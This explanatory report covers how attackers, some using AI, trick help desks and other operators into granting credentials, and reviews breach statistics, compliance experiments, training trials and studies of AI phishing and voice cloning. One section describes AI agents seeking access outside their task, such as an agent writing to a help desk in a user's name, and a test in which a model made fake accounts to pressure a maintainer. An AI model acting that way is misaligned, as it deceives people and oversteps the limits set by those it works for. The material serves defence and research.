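# How AI agents and attackers who use them could get credentials from human operators, and how operators can resist

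## Credentials, the people who can grant them, and three kinds of attacker

Social engineering, in computer security, is the practice of deceiving or pressuring a person into granting access to a system or giving away information. Instead of searching for a flaw in the software, the attacker needs only the agreement of someone who can already let people in, such as a help-desk worker who resets passwords or an engineer on call at night. An operator is anyone whose decision can grant access, including managers who approve requests and holders of cryptographic keys. Attackers have begun to use AI models to write their messages and imitate voices. AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser, a terminal or email to pursue a task over many steps, can also write to operators directly, sometimes without anyone having asked them to deceive.

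### What a credential is, and how multi-factor sign-in works

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of the right to enter, such as a password, a code, a login session or a cryptographic key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* defines the term more narrowly, as the record that ties a person's identity to their means of signing in, and calls the means themselves "authenticators". The broad sense suits the study of attacks better, since an attacker needs only something the system will accept.

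NIST sorts proofs of identity into three groups: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a phone or hardware key; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. Multi-factor sign-in requires proofs from at least two groups, on the assumption that a thief who has one will usually lack the other.

The user types a name and password, and the service checks them and asks for the second proof. This may be a short-lived code sent to the user's phone, a single-use code generated by an app, or a prompt that the user approves on the phone. With a hardware key, the service sends the key a random value, the key combines that value with a secret it stores, and the service checks the result. Once both proofs pass, the service issues what NIST lists as a session secret. The browser sends this secret with each later request so that the user doesn't have to sign in again for every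 page.

Some of these proofs are much easier to give away than others. A user can read a texted code aloud to a caller, or approve a prompt triggered by someone else's login attempt. Some hardware keys and passkeys are phishing-resistant, meaning the proof works only on the genuine site, so the user has nothing useful to pass on. Logging in with one still creates a session secret, which works for whoever holds it. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers now harvest session cookies and the long-lived tokens that let one online service act inside another. Kutscher is a vice-president at Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, which investigates break-ins for affected organisations.

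### The second way in

People lose phones and hardware keys and forget passwords. Account recovery restores their access, and some of it needs no human help. For example, a service can issue a recovery code in advance for the user to keep somewhere safe, but people lose these codes too. Saxe (2021), a guide for identity professionals, lists customer service and trusted intermediaries as recovery mechanisms, along with the option of offering no recovery at all. A company can hardly choose that option for its own staff, because one lost phone would then lock an employee out permanently.

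If the sign-in service goes down, the engineers who have to repair it cannot sign in through it, so organisations keep powerful emergency accounts reserved for crises. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes intruders who wrecked cloud infrastructure and so locked defenders out of their emergency accounts during the crisis.

Every such override is another way into the same account, and it is only as secure as the check the operator makes before granting it. Suppose, for illustration, that a hardware key stops every impostor at the login page but the help desk lets through one in fifty. A better hardware key would not reduce an attacker's chance of success on each call, and it may lead more attackers to call. Kutscher explains recent years in roughly this way, saying that attackers moved to live calls because automated controls against malicious email improved. The timing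 fits, but the figures alone cannot establish the cause.

McWalters (2026), in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, argues that targets such as average call length push help-desk staff to put speed ahead of verifying identity. Ordinary users make such checks too, because many can add a new sign-in device to their own account. NIST limits the code for adding a device to a single use within ten minutes, but warns that an attacker might still trick the user into entering the wrong code.

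### One account, five routes

Take an invented employee, Dana, who runs payroll at a freight company and signs in with a password and a phone.

Someone claiming to be Dana tells the help desk that her phone is gone. The help-desk worker decides whether to grant a new password and a new sign-in device, which together give the caller full control of the account. Or someone claiming to be from the IT department calls Dana, and she decides whether to hand over a code or authorise an outside application to read company data. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a campaign in the first half of 2025 in which callers obtained both kinds of consent and the victims later received extortion notes.

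On another day, Dana's phone shows a permission prompt, a yes-or-no request to approve a login or the next step of an AI agent working on her behalf. Dana again decides whether to approve it. Her approval grants one session or one action, though one session can be enough to empty a mailbox.

Then, on the night before payday, the on-call engineer gets a message that the payroll system has failed and that someone needs access immediately. The engineer decides whether to grant it, and can give administrator rights that Dana never had.

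The last route leads to the company's money rather than to Dana's account. The company's largest transfers need a signature from a cryptographic key, and the company has divided control of that key among several officers so that none of them can use it alone, a rule known as dual control. If the officers agree to a transfer, they produce a signed payment that the company may be unable to reverse.

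Dana is the operator in only two of these cases. However careful she is, the help desk, the engineer and the key holders can each give away something that belongs to her or the company without her knowledge.

### Who is asking

Any of the five requests could come from a person working without AI, a person using AI, or an AI agent that approaches people to complete its task. The type of public evidence differs for each, and there is much less of it for agents than for people.

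Attacks by people unaided by AI have the longest record, in company disclosures, court files and investigators' reports. Mandiant, for example, has tracked a criminal group it calls UNC3944, which has been active since at least early 2022 and overlaps with the group publicly known as Scattered Spider. UNC3944's members posed as employees and asked help desks to reset passwords and change multi-factor authentication settings. Mandiant also found criminals who bribed employees or contractors for their credentials. Logs can show what an intruder did with an account, but they may not show what software a caller was using, so in some of these cases "unaided" may mean only that nobody found evidence of AI.

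One kind of attacker is a person who uses AI, whether to write a better email or to have an agent carry out the whole attack. These cases are grouped together because a human intends the deception in each. Evidence about these attackers comes from incident responders and from AI companies, which can see what their users ask for. McWalters, drawing on Google's threat research and Mandiant's casework, reports that attackers clone executives' voices from recorded speeches and earnings calls and use the clones to deceive help desks.

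The broadest count is in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* by Verizon, an American telecoms company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supplied data on 793 attackers it had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker sought AI help with about 15 documented techniques. Phishing made up 44 per cent of the techniques for gaining first entry. Yet phishing's share of first entries in Verizon's own breach data has barely changed in several years, and Verizon infers that AI help may not be raising the success rate against organisations.

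That inference is weaker than it looks. The 793 are only the users one company caught, and asking for help doesn't show that they broke into anything. Phishing's share can also stay the same while more people fall for it, if attacks on software flaws grow just as fast.

Mandiant reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. But when a cloned voice fools a help-desk worker, that is also a human failure, so Mandiant's conclusion doesn't show how often AI helped cause such failures.

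An AI agent may also try to get credentials without having been instructed to deceive anyone. While doing a legitimate task, it finds that it lacks the access it needs and tries to get it through a person. An agent that Dana had asked to finish a payroll report might write to the help desk in her name to get a missing file. That would be an unsanctioned action, meaning one outside the limits of the task. Public evidence of such behaviour comes from tests and from developers' own disclosures. In a July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute, for example, a model made fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer.

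Breach statistics are of little help with these agents. Verizon sorts the parties behind a breach into outsiders, insiders and business partners. Its definitions mention criminal groups, governments, interns and even "Mother Nature", but not AI agents that exceed their instructions, so the absence of such agents from the yearly figures is very little evidence of how often they do this. A US Secret Service essay in the same volume describes autonomous AI that impersonates trusted contacts, but it treats such systems as tools of crime and cites no individual case.

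### How often attackers get in through people

Figures exist for human attackers, and the most quoted come from two annual studies. Their figures on software flaws are close, but they differ on almost everything that concerns people.

| | Mandiant | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to December 2025 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
| Cases | Its own investigations of targeted attacks | Confirmed breaches from almost a hundred contributors and from public disclosures |
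| Base for the percentages | Investigations with an identified entry route | About 20,000 breaches, leaving out errors and insider misuse |
| Software flaws | 32% | 31% |
| Live deception | Voice phishing, 11% | Pretexting, 6% |
| Deception by sent message | Email phishing, 6% | Phishing, 16% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 9% | 13% |

In Mandiant's cases, voice phishing, which is social engineering by voice call, has become the second most common way for attackers to get in, while email phishing has fallen from 22 per cent in 2022 to 6 per cent. Voice phishing was the most common way into cloud services, at 23 per cent of intrusions. It accounted for 14 per cent of cases in the Americas, but was not among the top three methods in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where the third most common accounted for 9 per cent.

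Verizon's figures rank the two methods in the opposite order, and definitions explain little of the difference. Verizon uses "pretexting" for any live exchange, whether by phone, text conversation or email thread, in which the attacker bases a request on a false identity or story. It uses "phishing" for a message meant to work without such an exchange. Mandiant makes much the same distinction between live engagement with a person and lures that involve none, but its 11 per cent covers only voice phishing. Verizon's figure is smaller even though its category is broader.

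The choice of cases probably matters more. Mandiant sees organisations that call in a specialist firm after a targeted attack. Verizon draws on material from police forces, insurers and forensic firms, and this year it expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns. A single campaign against one software flaw can add many victims to such a collection and shrink the share of everything else. So the claim that the telephone has overtaken email as a way in rests on Mandiant's caseload, while Verizon still finds that email is the main channel for social engineering.

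Verizon is also inconsistent about the trend. It calls the growth of pretexting substantial in one chapter, but in another it puts the total at roughly last year's level, within statistical error. The second reading is safer, because this was the first year in which Verizon tracked pretexting as an entry route, and that change alone lowered the share of credential abuse from 16 per cent to 13.

The two studies' figures should not be added together, because their percentages have different bases and the same break-in can appear in both. Mandiant is not among Verizon's listed contributors, but Verizon also includes publicly disclosed incidents, some of which Mandiant may have investigated. Verizon's records are anonymous, so outsiders cannot remove the duplicates. Adding percentages within Verizon's study is also risky, because one breach can involve several kinds of action. Credential abuse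 is the first step in 13 per cent of breaches and appears at some point in 39 per cent. The often-repeated figure of 62 per cent for the "human element" is broader still, since it covers any unintended human contribution to a breach.

The two studies also don't give the chance that a particular organisation will suffer an attack. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix for Verizon, points out that a case enters the data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it and a contributor had access to the details. Neither study counts help-desk workers who doubted a caller and refused a reset, so the figures cannot show how often operators refuse such requests.

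## What experiments show about compliance and security training

Breach statistics leave out the impostors whom operators turned away. Researchers who stage a deception can count the refusals, and they can change one feature of a request to see whether it affects compliance. Their subjects have mostly been nurses, university staff and office workers, so the results apply to help desks and on-call engineers only by analogy.

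### A doctor's order by telephone

In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues tested whether nurses would obey a dangerous order from a doctor they had never met. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reviews the study and its successors. A researcher posing as a doctor telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the drug's label. Hospital rules forbade telephoned orders, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. The caller claimed to be in a hurry and promised to sign the authorisation on arrival. The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before a patient received any.

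Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, and only one nurse asked who the caller was. In interviews afterwards, about half of those who had complied said they hadn't noticed the excessive dose. The others assumed a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. A clearer label might have helped the nurses who missed the dose, but not those who noticed it and trusted the doctor anyway. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed if anyone refused, so the rule against such orders had little effect on the wards.

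Hofling's team described the same situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. The size of the gap between what people predicted and what nurses did is uncertain, because the people surveyed were a different group, mostly students, and did not have an impatient doctor on the phone. Still, a professional's confidence that they would refuse is poor evidence that they would.

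In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment under conditions closer to ordinary hospital work. The caller used the name of a real physician whom the nurses knew, the drug was the familiar Valium, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give the overdose. So large a drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, even in samples this small, but the three changes were made together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused it. Employers can easily arrange for staff to consult each other, but the experiment doesn't establish that this would be enough by itself. Nurses who already knew what a dangerous dose of Valium looks like may not have needed a colleague to point it out.

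In a 2020 simulation that Simply Psychology also covers, an actor playing a senior physician gave 48 paediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and exactly half of the teams followed it. Across these studies, the share who obeyed ranged from about a tenth to nearly everyone, depending on the situation.

### Office keys and an unknown caller

Jan-Willem Bullée's experiments at the University of Twente in the Netherlands more closely resemble a request for a credential. In one, strangers visited employees in their offices and asked them for their office keys. *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (University of Twente, 2017) gives the results for 162 people. Of those who had received no warning, 59 per cent gave up the key, compared with 37 per cent of those whom the researchers had told beforehand how to recognise and handle social engineering.

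Bullée also tested voice calls, in which an unknown caller tried to persuade staff to download and run a program from an untrustworthy website. In this test of 92 people, 40 per cent of those who had not been warned complied, compared with 17 per cent of those who had. In an email test with 593 people, 19 per cent gave personal information in reply to a generic message and 29 per cent did so when the message had a personalised opening.

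Hardly anyone expects to behave like this. In *Psychological manipulation*, written for CREST, a British centre for security research, Bullée describes a survey of Dutch academic researchers in which none thought they would install the software and 3 per cent thought they would hand over the key. As with Hofling's nurses, the people who made the predictions were not the people who were tested, but the gap between prediction and behaviour is again very wide.

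In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues telephoned 48 academic staff in one building to test how long a warning stays effective. Some had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a printed reminder one week before the call, others two weeks before, and the rest served as a comparison group.

| Warning | People called | Complied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
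| None, or none remembered | 26 | 12 | 46% |
| One week before the call | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| Two weeks before the call | 11 | 6 | 55% |

The results suggest that the warning worked well for a week and was useless after two, but the groups are tiny. The researchers report that the one-week group differed significantly from each of the others (p = 0.031 and 0.022). Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for both comparisons, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

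A bigger problem is that the researchers counted anyone who could not recall the leaflet as unwarned. They had planned to warn two-thirds of the potential subjects, but only 22 of the 48 appear in the warned groups, which suggests that some people who received the leaflet and forgot it were counted in the comparison group. That could make the warning look more effective than it was, because the warned groups would then contain only people who had paid attention to it. It is still plausible that the effect fades, since other studies have found that what people learn in security training fades within one to five months. But the two-week figure is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests.

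### Authority, urgency, helpfulness and workload

People usually attribute successful deceptions to one of four causes. Only authority has much experimental support, and even that evidence is mixed when the person claiming authority is an impostor.

Most of the support comes from the experiments that Stanley Milgram began in the 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6 per cent continued to the maximum voltage. Obedience varied with the experimenter's legitimacy and directiveness, the distance between experimenter and participant, and group pressure to disobey. Such obedience still occurs. In one condition of *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*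 (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people pressed every switch they were told to press, though the scale ended at 150 volts rather than Milgram's 450.

Milgram's participants, however, were dealing with someone who really was in charge of the experiment, whereas an impostor only claims to be in charge. Bullée's thesis found no effect of using authority on whether people complied. Attackers' own accounts suggest that authority does help. Bullée (2018), in *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks*, analysed 74 scenarios from four books by social engineers and found that they used authority considerably more often than any other principle of persuasion. The books describe successful attacks, so they show what attackers like to use, but not whether it works better than the alternatives. A claim of authority may also matter most for requests that people would otherwise refuse, so it would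 make less difference when more than half of unwarned staff hand over a key to a stranger.

Signs of legitimacy that don't depend on the caller's word may matter more. The field study *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* compared features of fraudulent calls and found that forging the caller's number was extremely effective. Operators should therefore not treat the displayed number as proof of who is calling.

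The case that urgency increases compliance rests mostly on argument and accounts of incidents. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson reason that a live conversation pressures people to answer quickly, without the time to think that an email allows. That is plausible, but Hofling's caller told every nurse he was in a hurry, so the experiment can't show how many would have obeyed a doctor who wasn't.

The experiments also do not show how much helpfulness affects compliance. Bullée suggests in the CREST article that when a caller warns people about a danger to their computer, they feel they owe the caller something in return. But all the staff in the telephone experiment heard the same request, so their responses cannot be compared with responses to a less helpful caller. Staff who handed a key to a visitor may have been showing ordinary good manners, but the experimenters did not test this either.

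Workload is the explanation that managers can do most about, but the evidence for it is thin. McWalters argues from casework that call-time targets lead help desks to skip checks, without comparing busy and idle workers. In a 2022 simulation that varied mental load, 59 health-professional students watched an actor playing a senior anaesthetist persist with a failing procedure. Thirty-eight challenged the doctor directly, and, unexpectedly, the students under higher mental load did so more often. The study was small and came from a single institution, and mental load in a simulation differs from the pressure of a queue of impatient callers, so the result doesn't refute McWalters, but it shows why the claim about call-time targets needs its own test.

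### Two large trials of phishing training

Most organisations respond to these threats by training their staff. A common method is embedded training, in which the employer sends simulated phishing emails and shows a lesson to anyone who clicks. Early laboratory studies found that it worked well. But laboratory volunteers have set aside time to learn, and many early workplace studies had no untrained group for comparison. Without one, a fall in clicks could mean that staff learned something or that the later emails were easier to spot.

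*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) avoided that problem by assigning people at random. Starting in July 2019, the study followed 14,733 people for 15 months at a company with more than 56,000 employees, whose jobs ranged from logistics to finance. Each participant received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the participants saw a training page if they fell for one, and the other half did not.

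The group assigned to training clicked more often than the untrained group, on about 6.1 per cent of emails (3,593 clicks) compared with about 5.2 per cent (3,087 clicks). Its members were also more likely to go on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password. False reassurance may be one reason. In a survey after the experiment, 43 per cent of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, though only 151 of 1,000 people completed the survey. The training was also voluntary, so the trial did not test lessons that people must finish.

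In the same experiment, a cheaper measure, a short warning above the simulated email, cut clicks by almost two-thirds, from 3,964 to 1,427. A more detailed warning brought no statistically significant improvement over the short one. The true benefit may be smaller, since the company added these warnings only to its simulated emails and some staff may have learned that a warning meant an exercise. Even so, warning people while they are deciding whether to click seems to help much more than giving them a lesson after a mistake.

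*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. The trial covered 19,789 employees over eight monthly campaigns in 2023. The organisation had randomly assigned them to an untrained group or to one of four kinds of training. Each lesson was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and gave either general advice or advice about the email the person had just clicked on. People in the untrained group who clicked saw only an error page.

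This time training helped slightly, with trained employees failing 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The choice of email mattered far more, as failure rates ranged from 1.8 per cent for the least effective message to 30.8 per cent for the most effective. By the eighth month, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails. An attacker who can keep trying therefore doesn't need to identify the most susceptible employees at the start.

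The small effect is less surprising given how little time people spent on the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed only 24 per cent. Those who had completed an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of failing a later test than those who hadn't. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may explain part of the difference, because people who finished a page of text showed no such benefit. But people had to answer every question to finish the interactive lesson, whereas they only had to click once at the bottom to finish the page, so those who finished the interactive lesson may already have been more careful.

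The same trial found no significant link between failure and how long ago an employee had taken the compulsory annual security course. This suggests that the course doesn't give strong protection in the weeks after it. It could still have a small benefit that lasts for years, which this comparison could not detect because nearly everyone had taken the course at some point.

Ho and colleagues also describe a later, smaller study by Lain's team. Embedded training reduced failures slightly, but no more than emails that only warned staff of consequences for failing again. Training may therefore help because it reminds staff that phishing exists. That would fit Bullée's telephone experiment, where the people who resisted best had received a warning only a week before.

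These trials all measured how people respond to emails, so they don't show whether training makes a help-desk worker more likely to question a convincing caller.

### Does training at least make people report attacks?

Defenders of training reply that clicks are the wrong measure. They say trained employees are more likely to report suspicious messages, and one early report can let the security team remove an email from everybody's inbox. If that is true, training could be worthwhile even when the click rate barely changes.

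Lain and colleagues' data support the part of this argument about reporting. They gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and staff used it at a steady rate for all 15 months. About 10 per cent of reports on the simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Over the study's last five months, staff reports would have exposed 252 large phishing campaigns containing 28,830 emails.

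But they tested whether feedback raises reporting, not whether training does. People who were told that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. That comparison is imperfect, because the group without such feedback included some people who had only ever reported harmless emails. Ho and colleagues recorded clicks and time spent on lessons, but not reports. The defenders' claim may be right, but neither trial supports it, and a company might get the same reports by providing a visible reporting button and replying quickly to each report.

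Reporting also protects less well against phone calls than against mass emails. When the first worker reports a phishing email, thousands of copies may still be unread, so the security team has time to act, whereas a caller who obtains a password reset can use it immediately. A report can still warn the next worker the caller tries, but only if the first worker became suspicious.

UC San Diego Health's security chief, Scott Currie, told HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) that successful attacks are inevitable and that the organisation still relies on both technology and training to limit the risk. Ariana Mirian, who worked on the trial there, instead argues in Marketplace's *Why cybersecurity training isn’t enough to stop phishing hacks* (2025) for stronger systems that can compensate for human error.

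### Why even excellent judgement is usually wrong about fraud

Even if training worked far better than it did in either trial, most of a help-desk worker's suspicions could still be wrong. If 1 call in 10,000 were fraudulent, and a worker suspected 95 per cent of fraudulent callers and only 1 per cent of honest ones, fewer than 1 in 100 of the callers the worker suspected would be fraudulent.

Out of 10,000 calls, one is a fraud, and the worker has a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The other 9,999 callers are honest, and the worker wrongly suspects 1 per cent of them, or about 100 people. So the worker suspects about 101 callers, of whom on average 0.95 are frauds, and is right about 0.9 per cent of the time when suspecting a caller.

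In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are fraudulent, *c* the share of frauds that the worker suspects and *w* the share of honest callers wrongly suspected, then:

share of suspicions that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

The rarity of fraud drives the result, as the figures for the same worker in busier conditions show.

| Frauds per 10,000 calls | Frauds suspected | Honest callers suspected | Suspicions that are right |
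|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |

Teaching the worker to catch every fraud would raise the share in the first row only from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent. Cutting wrongful suspicion to one honest caller in a thousand would raise it to about 9 per cent. But training that urges people to be more suspicious may well lead them to suspect more honest callers.

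Real rates of fraudulent calls are hard to find, but email gives some idea of the scale. HealthTech reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and that its filter blocks half of them. The article estimates that even a filter that worked 99.9 per cent of the time could let through roughly 15,000 malicious emails, which would be one in a thousand of those delivered. Each employee would receive, on average, less than one malicious email a month, along with about 650 others.

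Lain and colleagues' reporting button shows the effect in practice. Staff sent in 7,191 reports, not counting those about the simulated emails. Of these, 3,531 concerned harmless messages, 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters, and only about 18 per cent concerned anything worse. The company could cope because software checked the reports first and passed 689 of them to a person, about one and a half a day. Mistaken reports took little work to handle, so the company could encourage people to report whenever they were in doubt.

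On a help desk, a false suspicion can do much more harm. A worker who takes 50 calls a day would get one fraudulent call in 200 working days and wrongly suspect an honest colleague every other day. If the worker refuses each time, about a hundred honest people lose access for every fraud stopped. Many of them will complain, and the worker will rarely learn that a suspicion was justified. The worker would naturally stop acting on such suspicions, much as engineers learn to ignore alarms that are usually false and users learn to approve login prompts without reading them.

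Suppose the worker ends each suspicious call and rings the person back on a number already on record, which takes two minutes. Checking only the 101 suspicious callers would take less than three and a half hours per 10,000 calls, but it would still miss the 5 per cent of frauds that raised no suspicion. If each attempt were independent and nobody raised the alarm, an attacker who called 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting past a worker with that miss rate at least once.

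Calling back all 10,000 people would close that gap but take 333 hours. An organisation can save most of that time by calling back only for the few requests that would give the caller control of an account, such as a password reset or a new sign-in device. The worker calls back for every such request, whether or not the caller seems suspicious.

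## What AI adds to phishing and phone fraud

To deceive an operator, an attacker has to research the target, write a message, sound like the right person, keep up a conversation and try again after each refusal. AI can now do all of this. In most published trials it was no more persuasive than a skilled person, but it cost far less, so an attacker who needs only one success can afford many more attempts. In all of these trials, humans instructed the AI to deceive, so the results do not cover agents that deceive without being told to.

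### Research and writing

Spear phishing is phishing with a message tailored to one recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people recruited in and around universities to four groups, sent each person one email, and counted clicks on its link. The control group received a lightly adapted spam message. The second group received an email written by human experts, and the third received emails that AI had researched and written alone. The fourth received emails produced with AI in the same way, but with a person checking the AI's work and editing it where necessary. The researchers later published the same click rates in a journal article, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026).

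*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger trial on 7,741 email addresses at a university. For some recipients, an AI was given only the address, searched the web for its owner and wrote a personalized email. Others got one of two generic emails, one written by AI and one by a person. A phishing researcher also wrote individual emails to 100 people by hand.

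| Type of email | Clicks, Heiding and colleagues | Clicks, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.7% (AI), 4.1% (human) |
| Human expert | 54%, one email for the whole group | 24.2%, individual emails |
| AI, personalised | 54% | 10.4% |
| AI with human edits | 56% | Not tested |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0 per cent for the AI emails, but they based that rate on emails sent and their other rates on emails delivered. In the table, all rates from their trial are based on emails delivered.

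The two trials gave different results on whether AI can match an expert. The smaller trial had groups of about 25, so a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 71 per cent, and the trial could easily have missed a large difference. Its experts also wrote one email for everyone in their group. In the larger trial, the human writer used the same information as the AI, wrote to each person individually and got more than twice the AI's click rate. That comparison was fairer, but its AI emails came from small open models running on one graphics processor, while the smaller trial used a leading model of 2024. The models of late 2026 would probably do better than those used in either trial.

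Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. That is probably too high, because most of the generic emails went to people for whom the search had found no public profile, and those people seldom clicked. Among recipients with a public profile, 3.3 to 7.6 per cent clicked on the generic emails, depending on the group, with an average of about 6 per cent. Among these recipients, personalisation somewhat less than doubled the click rate.

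Clicking was harmless in both trials, but the recipients had different reasons to be careful. Heiding's volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails for a $5 gift card or donation, so an unexpected message would have seemed less suspicious to them than to an employee at work. But only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, and some may never have opened the email. Czybik's recipients were reading their work email, where a bad link could have done real harm. The university had sent them training material a week earlier and told them to delete suspicious messages, though it also let the test emails past its spam filter. Both trials measured clicks, and a person who clicks may still refuse to enter a password.

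In Heiding and colleagues' trial, the AI gathered accurate and useful information about 88 per cent of people, found little of use about 8 per cent and identified the wrong person in 4 per cent of cases. The volunteers made this easier by giving their university and field when they signed up. The team also did the same research and writing by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per target. The AI used roughly four cents' worth of computing for each.

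Czybik and colleagues spent about three cents per AI-written email, or about 30 cents per click. Their human writer took seven minutes per email, or about 29 minutes per click. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but they had no data on how often a phishing click leads to a payment, so they used the rate from legitimate marketing.

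The AI emails were least effective against people with the most public information, who clicked on 6.3 per cent of them. People with a small amount clicked on 12.7 per cent, and people with a moderate amount clicked on 12.1 per cent. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the concrete details that make an email feel personal. People with a large public presence may also be more careful with email. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, recommends reducing the personal information that others can link to an email address. The trial gives that advice only limited support, because deleting half of a long public profile might leave a shorter one that the AI can use more effectively.

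The evidence on automatic filters is mixed. The university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the team exposed it to the attacks. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to judge 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It flagged 97.25 per cent of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to establish how often it wrongly flags legitimate mail. A filter that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of legitimate mail, too much for any office to work with, would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18.

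### Voices

A cloned voice is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 US residents and played pairs of recordings to 304 listeners. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11 per cent of pairs in which two different people had similar voices, so listeners weren't just answering "same" to everything.

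Clones were less convincing in a newer and larger study, *VIPBench* (Tang, 2026), which collected judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. In 41 per cent of responses, listeners thought a clone and a real recording of the same speaker came from different people. The two studies used different speakers and perhaps different cloning software, so the difference in results doesn't show that famous voices are harder to fake.

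Barrington's listeners did not know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that people remember the voices of partners and close friends in detail, so clones of those voices may be less convincing to them. Knowing the speaker less well may not help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment with a clone of a university professor's voice, in which people who knew the professor correctly recognised the clone in only 37 per cent of cases.

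A help-desk worker at a large company usually doesn't know the caller's voice, so an attacker posing as an employee needs only a plausible one. Voice cloning helps the attacker most when the operator knows the real person's voice and treats it as proof of identity, as an executive assistant might when the boss seems to be calling.

Other experiments ask listeners whether a voice is real or synthetic. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people this question. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements, and compared the results with those from the same game in 2021. Guessing would give 50 per cent in every cell.

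| Study | Listeners | AI voices spotted | Real voices recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Earlier game, 2021 | 472 | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |

Players in 2026 spotted fakes almost as well as players in 2021, but they mistook real voices for fakes more often. Players did worse than average on fake voices from commercial services, which are easy for anyone to obtain, spotting only 61.3 per cent of them. The players had chosen to take part and were mostly young, so they may not represent the public.

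Distrusting real voices would be a serious problem on a help desk, where fraudulent calls are much rarer than fakes were in the game. If 1 call in 10,000 used a synthetic voice and a worker was as accurate as the 2026 players, only about 1 in 5,000 of the calls the worker suspected would actually use one.

Most of these studies used recordings of ordinary sentences. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls, and its 22 participants were right 37.5 per cent of the time, less often than if they had guessed. They listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the scripts contained the same pauses and filler words for human and synthetic speakers. The 16 recordings came from only two human and two synthetic voices, so one misleading voice could account for much of the result. As in the other listening studies, participants had nothing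 to lose if they were wrong.

Practice seems to do little to help people recognise AI voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make them better at identifying them. Müller and Choong told players the right answer after each recording, and accuracy rose from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent after more than 15. Some of that rise may be because better players kept playing. A software detector scored 94.5 per cent on the same task, but Müller and Choong warn that such detectors often fail on voices from systems not included in their training data.

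### Live conversation

An attacker who wants to automate phone fraud needs AI that can hold a conversation, because a recording can't answer questions. For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built an automated caller and tested it on 240 people who were playing a secretary at an invented company. It tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number, all fictitious, and succeeded with 124 people (52 per cent).

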